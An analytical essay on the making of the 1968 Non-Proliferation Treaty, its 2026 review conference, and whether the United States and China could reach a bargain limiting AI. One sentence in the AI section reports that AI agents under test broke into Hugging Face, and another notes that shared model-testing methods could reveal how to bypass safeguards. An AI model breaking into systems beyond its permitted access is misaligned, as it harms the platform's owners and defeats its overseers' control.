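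Washington eventually gave up the Multilateral Force, which Moscow and almost all European governments opposed. Moscow accepted wording that left NATO's existing arrangements alone. Nuclear states would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". The text did not mention planning among allies, the aircraft and missiles that carried the weapons, or American bombs stored in Europe under American guard. West German forces could therefore keep training to use weapons that the United States would release to them in a war.

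In January 1967 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, assured the West German ambassador that the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. American officials did not want to publicize this too widely, because the US nuclear weapons in Western Europe were aimed at the Soviet bloc. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on this point because neither made the other admit publicly what the text allowed.

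### The identical drafts of August 1967

*Nuclear Treaty* (The Press, 1967) reported in June that Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had finished the draft non-proliferation treaty except for a clause on verification. According to an American record summarised by the NonPro Archive (2023), the two sides had also traded smaller points. The United States accepted a Soviet article on peaceful nuclear energy and agreed that the nuclear powers should have a veto over amendments, and the Soviets agreed to leave out, for the time being, an article on security assurances.

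On 24 August the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts to the committee. The same day, American embassies received the US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which explained the text and asked other governments to support it. Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, said the issue was "not whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not" but whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse. Hughes had made a similar argument in 1921, when he started from existing fleets and dismissed talk of national needs.

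Article III, on inspections, was blank. The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to inspect nuclear plants in every non-nuclear state. West Germany, Italy and their partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, already inspected one another and did not want a second set of inspectors. Moscow distrusted Euratom because all its members belonged to NATO. In November the United States proposed an article it had worked out with the Euratom countries, under which states would make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other countries".

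Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat, told American officials in December that leaders in Moscow regarded this proposal as an ultimatum. He also warned that the non-nuclear states were ganging up on both superpowers and that only a month or two remained to reach agreement. In January 1968 the Soviets accepted the American text. An American official told a West German colleague that the Soviets had first seen the treaty as a measure against West Germany but now feared that nuclear weapons would spread elsewhere. American analysts thought that the Chinese tests and the 1967 Arab–Israeli war had probably helped change their minds.

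### What the other states changed

Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, expected hard negotiations over inspections, and a British diplomat feared a "free-for-all" once other countries raised their objections. Between August 1967 and June 1968 they won several changes:

| Subject | August 1967 draft | Final treaty | Main advocates of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear technology | A right to develop it | Also a duty to help others obtain it, with attention to poorer regions | Mexico |
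| Disarmament | General language in the preamble | A promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith | Mexico and other non-aligned states |
| Reviews | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks | Sweden |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a conference to decide on an extension | Italy and West Germany |

Mexico did more than any other country to improve the terms for non-nuclear states. It was the first to suggest a separate article on disarmament, and in May 1968, when Washington thought the text was finished, it proposed more amendments. One called for negotiations to stop the manufacture and improvement of nuclear weapons. The State Department objected that verifying such a ban would mean standing guard over every weapon, and told its delegates to keep a "common front" with the Soviets against the amendments. Mexico did not get the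 tougher disarmament article, but the superpowers accepted some of its wording on peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

The United States and the Soviet Union made concessions where they had little to lose. The promise to share reactor technology helped their nuclear industries find customers, and Article VI, on disarmament, contained no numbers or deadlines. The treaty's time limit was a bigger concession, because the nuclear states would have to ask the others to extend the treaty in 1995.

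Other objections failed. According to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, Egypt's delegate pointed out that the drafts forbade nuclear states to help others build a bomb but did not forbid non-nuclear states to do the same, though some of them would soon know how. The final treaty did not close this gap.

### The vote of June 1968

The co-chairmen did not need every committee member's consent. In late summer 1967 the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, told Foster that the committee could not endorse the treaty without unanimity, but that the two of them could find a way to send it to the General Assembly anyway. A note to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records the exchange.

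An American plan of April 1968 for winning the vote proposed isolating countries that were close to having a bomb, such as India, from the "overwhelming majority" that had no prospect of one. The treaty offered most countries a real shared benefit, because they were giving up something they could not have built and they gained if their neighbours gave it up too.

On 12 June the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including those of France, India, Brazil and Argentina. The vote did not commit any state to sign, and Israel voted in favour but never signed. More than 50 states signed on 1 July, but West Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Pakistan and Brazil did not.

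### India, Brazil, West Germany and Italy

The countries that could hope to build a bomb resisted the treaty most. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China had tested its first bomb two years later. In December 1967 the Canadian high commissioner warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that India could lose economic aid and nuclear cooperation if it refused to sign. She replied that with China at India's back and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines", she had to keep the option of producing nuclear weapons. Her foreign secretary said that India would not give up an iota of its independence.

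Vikram Sarabhai, who ran India's atomic energy commission and opposed building nuclear explosives, told an American official what would change his mind about the treaty. The superpowers would have to freeze their own nuclear forces, give non-nuclear states stronger guarantees against nuclear threats, and apply the same rule on peaceful nuclear explosives to every country. The superpowers would not do the first two, and the treaty allowed only nuclear states to make peaceful nuclear explosives. They could penalize India for refusing to sign, as Canada threatened to do, but China would still have the bomb.

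India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and called the test peaceful. By then India could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty only by disarming, because the treaty recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China had first tested a little over two years before that date. Pakistan would not sign unless India did.

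Brazil also complained of inequality. It wanted to make nuclear explosives for large construction projects, which both superpowers were then considering, but such explosives could also be used as weapons. Brazilian diplomats told Rusk that they would not accept a "technological freeze for 25 years", and American analysts reported that many Brazilians saw the treaty as an affront to their country's sovereignty. Rusk expected Argentina and Chile to delay if Brazil did. None of the three joined until the 1990s.

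West Germany and Italy were different because they depended on American protection. West German leaders worried that the treaty might outlast NATO and leave their country without American nuclear protection or the right to replace it. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, feared that it would give Moscow a permanent excuse to interfere in Germany. Washington gave Bonn so many reassurances that President Lyndon Johnson joked in July 1968 that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty as it stands now". West Germany signed in November 1969, after Willy Brandt became chancellor.

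Some Italian officials said that giving up nuclear weapons for good meant permanent "second class" status. Officials at the Italian foreign ministry were shocked when the superpowers presented the full text in January 1968, even though Fisher had mentioned the possibility to an Italian diplomat a few days before. Italy's complaint resembles the French one of 1921, but this time the excluded country was an ally that could not easily refuse. Italy and West Germany both ratified in 1975.

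### Why two rivals may deny a weapon to others

Political scientists have usually explained the NPT in one of two ways. In the first, strong states act as a cartel and force weak ones to obey. In the second, a grand bargain, non-nuclear states willingly give up the bomb in return for technology, promises of disarmament and the assurance that their neighbours will give it up too. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty needed both. The superpowers had to work together to coerce some states, but this was feasible only if most states complied willingly.

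On this account, experience with their own allies led the two rivals to want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. France left NATO's military command in 1966, six years after its first nuclear test, and China broke with the Soviet Union at about the same time as it was building a bomb. Each superpower had therefore seen an ally with nuclear weapons become harder to lead. A new nuclear state in the rival's camp might have weakened the rival's hold on its allies, but it would also have been one more country able to start a nuclear war.

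The United States and the Soviet Union could each have restrained their own allies separately. But if Washington had kept the bomb from West Germany and Japan while Moscow let its friends build one, the Americans would have spent effort weakening their own side. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews by historians and political scientists, Maddux and Macdonald (2017) summarise Coe and Vaynman's argument that collusion let the superpowers share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other.

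An invented example shows why coercion and bargaining depend on each other. Suppose that 20 states could build a bomb. Five want one whatever happens, and the other 15 will go without if they get help with reactors and none of their neighbours builds one. The superpowers can coerce five states if they work together, but either one alone can coerce only two. Each new nuclear state frightens two neighbours into building a bomb.

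| Enforcement | Help for the 15 willing states | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---:|
| Both superpowers | Yes | 0 |
| One superpower alone | Yes | 9 |
| Both superpowers | No | 15 |

In the second row, three determined states get the bomb and six neighbours follow them. In the third row, all 20 states want a bomb and the superpowers can stop only five. Nuclear weapons spread if either the help or the collusion is missing.

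The superpowers offered other states several incentives to comply. They offered nuclear technology to everyone, and the United States gave its allies a place in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and renewed its promises to defend them. Many states also wanted a promise that nuclear weapons would never be used against a country that had none, but the superpowers' rivalry prevented this. In February 1968 the Americans suggested such a promise, with an exception for attacks that a nuclear state supported. The Soviet diplomat Vorontsov refused because it would have protected West Germany, which had American nuclear weapons on its soil. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also disliked the idea. Non-aligned states got only a promise of help through the UN Security Council.

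#### How good the evidence is

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with records of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and with a data set of how each reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty has greatly reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect earlier studies had not found.

The American documents fit the idea of collusion well. In May 1968 Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Moscow was thinking of publicly pressing West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rusk advised against it and said he believed Bonn would sign. In October, two months after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, American and Soviet officials were still sharing information about which countries were holding out. That same month a Japanese official told the American ambassador that Moscow was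 pressing Japan hard to sign, so Washington did not have to threaten its own ally.

Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, thinks Coe and Vaynman put too much weight on France and China. He attributes the cooperation mainly to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the growing equality of the two arsenals, which gave both governments a reason to stabilise Europe. The documents partly support him, since American officials also believed West Germany had been Moscow's first concern. But Soviet interest in the treaty grew after 1964 as other countries came closer to building a bomb, and Nuti's explanation does not account for that as easily.

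Collusion also weakened when a superpower needed the country in question. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Hal Brands, another reviewer, quotes the former US defense secretary Harold Brown as saying of Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being." The number of nuclear states might have stayed low even without the treaty. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who argues that what leaders needed to survive in office may have mattered more than international rules. By 2008 five more countries had built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, had given them up. That is far fewer than the 15 in the forecast, but the forecast covered countries with a motive to build the weapons, whether or not they would act on it.

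*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at suppliers. It argues that fewer countries can build weapons when suppliers of nuclear materials form a cartel, and that a cartel is harder to maintain when several great powers compete.

### Why France and China waited until 1992

France and China had nothing to give up by signing, since the treaty counted both as nuclear-weapon states. They objected to the two superpowers' leadership. French officials called the treaty a sham that would neither stop the spread of weapons nor bring disarmament, and Pierre Messmer, the defence minister, said in 1968 that it would tie non-nuclear states more closely to the nuclear powers. China denounced it as an attempt to preserve a monopoly.

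France was less hostile in practice. It told the General Assembly that it would behave as if it had signed, and its officials privately assured the Soviets that France would encourage West Germany to join. A nuclear France benefited from a non-nuclear Germany, and it could get that benefit without accepting the superpowers' authority.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and France in August. The rivalry between the two blocs was over, so signing no longer looked like submission to the superpowers. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had also found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, much of it built with imported equipment, which embarrassed countries that exported nuclear technology from outside the treaty. China also wanted to repair its reputation after the killings in Beijing in 1989. It is hard to say which reason counted most, but the superpowers' pressure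 and side payments had not been enough to bring either country in during the previous 24 years.

### The test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention

France and China had already refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote it in Moscow in less than two weeks, and more than a hundred states soon signed. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The rule was the same for everyone, but it was easier for the three countries that wrote it to accept because they had already done hundreds of tests of the kinds it banned. China had not yet tested at all and called the treaty a fraud. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not resume atmospheric testing in response.

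In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the superpowers wrote a treaty that bound them like everyone else. Britain had presented a draft in 1969, and President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons later that year. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, as they had in 1967, but the 1971 drafts did not allow any member to keep the weapon.

| | Limited Test Ban | NPT | Biological Weapons Convention |
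|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1963 | 1968 | 1972 |
| Main burden | States that still needed tests in the open | Non-nuclear states | All members equally |
| France joined | Never | 1992 | 1984 |
| China joined | Never | 1992 | 1984 |
| Who can block an amendment | Each of the three authors | Each nuclear-weapon member, and each member of the IAEA's board | No single state |

The Biological Weapons Convention applied the same terms to every member, which removed the main grievance against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but did not make the convention effective. The NPT placed inspectors in the countries that had resented it, but the convention had no inspections, which was why France did not sign at first. Complaints went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, as President Boris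 Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992.

### Timing, authorship and dependence

The NPT meets the timing test better than either naval settlement. The superpowers agreed on its main terms, the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and the exception for states that already had them, before the August draft went to the committee. They had consulted their allies, and they settled inspections later, but no other government had a chance to reopen the division of states into two classes.

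Others besides the superpowers shaped the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Euratom influenced the inspection article, and Mexico and other states added promises that the superpowers had not planned to make. Unlike Article XIX of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, these changes did not alter the treaty's strategic effect. In 1970, non-nuclear members still had to go without the bomb, while the nuclear powers could build more.

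The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states before it took effect. It then operated without France and China for 22 years. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, yet the other members stayed. At the start, however, the treaty may have depended on West Germany. The Soviet Union had wanted the treaty largely because of Germany, and it completed its ratification only in March 1970, after West Germany had signed. If West Germany had refused, the Soviet Union might have lost interest.

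Rivals can form a two-power core, but the superpowers faced a different problem from Hughes, who had to get Britain, the United States and Japan to limit their own fleets in 1922. The superpowers agreed in 1968 on what other countries must not have, and did not limit their own missiles by treaty until 1972. They found it easier to agree on preventing a German or Indian bomb than on the size of each other's arsenals.

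### The grievance in 2026

In 1995 the members extended the NPT indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to demand more disarmament. By then events had also confirmed Richard Rosecrance's warning about another weakness in the treaty. In a 1968 State Department study, he wrote that a country could legally reach a state of "nuclear pregnancy", with everything ready for a bomb, and then leave the treaty. He thought the United States could best prevent this by keeping its forces and commitments abroad.

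New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not talking.

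The NPT's members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes an open quarrel among the nuclear states. The United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020. A Chinese official replied that American proposals for talks among several powers were a way for the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others.

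Yet the same five governments worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft document. The summary in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) shows how much they and other delegations took out or weakened:

- a call for a successor to New START
- a commitment not to use nuclear weapons first
- pauses in producing material for bombs
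- criticism of states that were modernising or enlarging their arsenals
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely
- references to keeping nuclear weapons under human control

This is fairly strong evidence that nuclear rivals can still defend their shared privileges when they agree on little else. They did not get everything they wanted, because the many supporters of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests stopped the United States from deleting the language that backed the treaty.

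The conference failed mostly for another reason. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward for adoption. This was the third review conference in a row to end without adopting a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional dispute caused each deadlock and argues that these conferences should not focus on such disputes.

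Without the dispute over Iran, the non-nuclear states might have accepted a document that gave them very little, though they were unhappy with it. Ireland, speaking for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said that the nuclear states should have shown more flexibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear states that if they ignored their side of the bargain, they were wrong to assume others would keep theirs. RIA Novosti reported in June that the Russian foreign ministry did not regard the lack of an agreed document as a tragedy.

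The grievance may also be about which countries the nuclear powers fear. In a discussion published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Jayita Sarkar asks why the Chinese and Indian tests made American officials so afraid of a chain of new nuclear states when the British and French tests and Israel's capability had not.

Members can leave the NPT on three months' notice, but the failed conference did not lead to mass withdrawals. Petrovics (2026) argues in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that superpower cooperation made wider nuclear security possible, and that superpower rivalry is now eroding it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that agreement by consensus is hard to sustain once powerful states think they can gain more through bilateral pressure.

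On 19 November Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on how to reduce nuclear risks and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they gave no timetable and announced no talks on cutting their own arsenals. Trump has wanted a three-way treaty since his first term, but China has always refused because it has far fewer weapons than the other two.

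## Whether the United States and China can reach a bargain

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit anything, and neither had publicly proposed specific cuts, as the United States did at the Washington conference when it listed ships to scrap.

### The written record, 2024 to 2026

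| Meeting | Outcome for AI | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Each government separately |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in matching words |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan to open a dialogue | Officials, in remarks; nothing signed |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Both governments, in nearly matching lists |
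| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control, "joint guardrails" and a rule for military decisions | One side only for each item |

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology, and no second round followed before President Biden left office. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. It is still the only rule on the use of AI that both have put in writing, and it does not define its terms or provide a way to verify compliance.

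Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue but signed nothing on guardrails, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the wider aim as a relationship of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity.

The Washington summit in September produced more. Trade negotiators prepared for it in talks that China Daily described as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

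Each government then published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) match in substance. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two lists side by side, and their wording differs slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese list kept the ordinary term.

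In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report or what a notice would contain. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The published terms do not make clear whether Washington would have had to inform Beijing of the break-in.

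CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in Washington, but the analysts it cites thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### What each side reported from Shenzhen

The two governments' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November overlapped less. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence.

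Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Yet at the same summit he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

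These views would be consistent if Trump were willing to accept measures with China but not global ones. That position would allow a two-power agreement but rule out the wider one that is supposed to follow. China, however, wants a wider forum. On 28 September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

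In a television interview the day after Shenzhen, Bessent claimed that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it, one requiring humans to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and another under which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would require a person to take part every time AI chose a target, while the second would allow a commander to approve an operation in the morning and let AI choose targets for the rest of the day.

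No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Bessent may well be right that Xi agreed, because Xi's own remarks on human control are consistent with this. But only one government has described the rule, and its description does not make clear what either army would have to do.

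### Whether the dialogue has met since September

China's commerce ministry called the September talks in New York the two countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, declined to give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to the responsible department. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the exchange as due. It added that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

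Bessent had said a week earlier that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments may therefore count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

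### The sceptics' case

Some American critics think an agreement limiting AI would be worse than none. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why China might want one. They argue that China intends to cheat, because American law would bind American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They also argue that China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down.

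They also think that nobody could verify limits on AI. The same model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". The competition depends on chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, which they believe inspectors can neither check nor cap.

Dodge and Hochberg expect even cooperation on peaceful uses of AI to spread dangerous abilities, as cooperation on nuclear energy did. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, and some of the knowledge and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

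Those who argue that China acts in bad faith cite, among other evidence, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of attacking about thirty targets, and broke into roughly four. The campaign shows that China will use AI against foreign companies, but it is weaker evidence that China would break a treaty, because China had signed no agreement that forbade such spying.

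China may also want limits less strongly than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Neither its list of results from September nor its account of Shenzhen mentions a cap on chips or training. Ferguson sees the same Chinese weakness but draws the opposite conclusion, that the United States should negotiate while China has a reason to. Ferguson disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg mainly about whether the American lead will last and whether it is worth more than the safety a treaty might provide.

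The Trump administration has mostly acted as though it prefers a lead in AI to a bargain with China. In September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Andrew Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, advised Trump to preserve American leverage and not to trade away any lasting strategic advantage.

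On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The same day, Mao Ning criticised "closed, exclusive" circles when a reporter asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the chip restrictions could strain the two countries' improving relations.

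The restrictions do not rule out a bargain. Trump could trade chip controls as Hughes traded his unfinished ships, and Roytburg reports that loosening them was among Xi's main requests in September. So far Trump has taken what Bessent called a "very firm line". The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them. The United States could therefore easily agree to sell more H200s, but China would gain little from it.

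Both governments also lack officials who understand frontier AI and can commit their country to a rule. The Treasury leads the American side of the talks, but the Commerce Department controls chip exports. Bessent has had to play down his differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. China's foreign ministry would not answer a question about the date of the talks. Asia Society had found that neither country has a single body with clear authority to evaluate advanced models.

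At Washington in 1921, Kato Tomosaburo was both an admiral who had planned Japan's fleet and a minister who could overrule his own naval adviser. It is hard to name anyone in the US or Chinese delegation today who combines expertise and authority in the same way.

### Narrow agreements

People who favour a smaller agreement can accept much of this. Bessent himself argued in November that the two countries could compete over AI and still agree that people should make the gravest military decisions. On 23 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the UN Security Council to begin with rules that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and later a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

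Both men have a commercial interest in their proposals. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements. That is a reason to examine the details of the proposals, but an alert about a runaway model would be useful whoever suggested it.

The sceptics' objections are much weaker against a channel for reporting incidents than against a cap. If China hid an accident, the United States would be no worse informed than it is now, unless it had come to rely on the channel and stopped looking for accidents itself. A warning would not slow American research. A government that hid a serious incident would also risk discovery, because the victims might notice it themselves.

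A channel for reporting accidents does not address deliberate attacks like the 2025 spying campaign, since the government behind an attack will not report it. The dialogue is also supposed to cover more than alerts. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and those methods could reveal how to bypass a model's safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment, which supports cooperation, has given a similar warning.

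Some Chinese commentators want the channel to have firm rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November talks in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (in Chinese):

- The two governments would agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report.
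- They would give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

These rules would remove most of the vagueness in the September lists. They would also make the channel harder to agree on, because a deadline and a penalty would make what is now a courtesy obligatory. The same article quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could try out cooperation while the federal government moves slowly. California cannot make a treaty with China, but most of the leading American AI companies are based in the state.

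Starting with an agreement on accidents has a Cold War precedent. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. They agreed to their first limits on missiles eight months later. But they had been negotiating over missiles since 1969, so the notification agreement probably did not cause the larger bargain. The United States and China have no such negotiation under way.

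### Britain and America, or America and Japan

Equal battle fleets suited Britain and the United States because Britain had a lead that it expected to lose and could not afford to defend.

The United States leads China in computing power, and its government does not expect to lose that lead soon. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is among the largest data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

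By this measure, China's position is closer to Japan's in 1921 than to America's. It faces a richer rival that can outbuild it, and it might accept a lower limit to avoid a race it would lose. But Japan had more reason to accept 60 per cent than China would have to accept a similar ratio. Distance helped to protect Japan, but a cyberattack crosses the Pacific almost instantly. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, a country with inferior AI has no comparable protection.

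China may also expect to catch up. If its leaders trust their chip industry, they could put off talks until China has caught up and refuse any ratio that would bind them for fifteen years.

Pride would make an unequal ratio even harder to agree on. China's September list describes the relationship as one of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Xi repeated those terms in Shenzhen. Kato Tomosaburo persuaded his countrymen to accept a lower ratio for the sake of peace, but within fourteen years the Japanese navy was demanding equality.

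### Equal limits and frozen limits

Suppose that a treaty limited the largest data centre in each country. If Colossus 2 counts as 100 and Horinger stands in for China's largest site, at 7, some possible rules would work like this:

| Rule | American limit | Chinese limit | Effect |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 7 | Neither can grow |
| Equal percentage cuts of half | 50 | 3.5 | Both give up half |
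| The 5:3 ratio of 1922 | 100 | 60 | China can grow to almost nine times its present size |
| Equal limits at the American level | 100 | 100 | China can grow to fourteen times its present size |
| Equal limits at half the American level | 50 | 50 | The United States gives up half; China can grow sevenfold |

The freeze and the percentage cuts favour the United States because they make its lead permanent. Equal limits favour China because the United States would have to shut down half of its largest site at once, while China would give up nothing and might need years to reach its limit.

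Setting limits in proportion to existing strength, as Hughes did, would leave China with 7 per cent of the American limit, whereas even France and Italy each received a third in 1922. China could also complain, as France did, that the baseline was unfair, since American export controls are partly responsible for its low starting point.

One data centre is a rough guide to a whole country's computing power. China has other sites, and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, so the national gap could be narrower or wider than the gap in these figures.

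By Raschka's calculation, China's best publicly available models are only about three months behind America's. If a treaty froze the abilities of models instead of the size of data centres, China would start only slightly behind. If it set the same ceiling for both countries, at the present American level, China might reach it by spring. The United States could still run many more copies of its models, but it could no longer use its extra computing power to make better ones.

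Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year. At that rate, making up for a fourteenfold disadvantage in computing would take roughly two and a half years, yet the gap between the two countries' models is only three months.

Several things could explain the difference. A developer does not need the world's largest data centre to train a competitive model, and leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Dodge and Hochberg also believe that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of Western models. If they are right, and other Chinese companies do the same, freezing American models would slow Chinese progress too.

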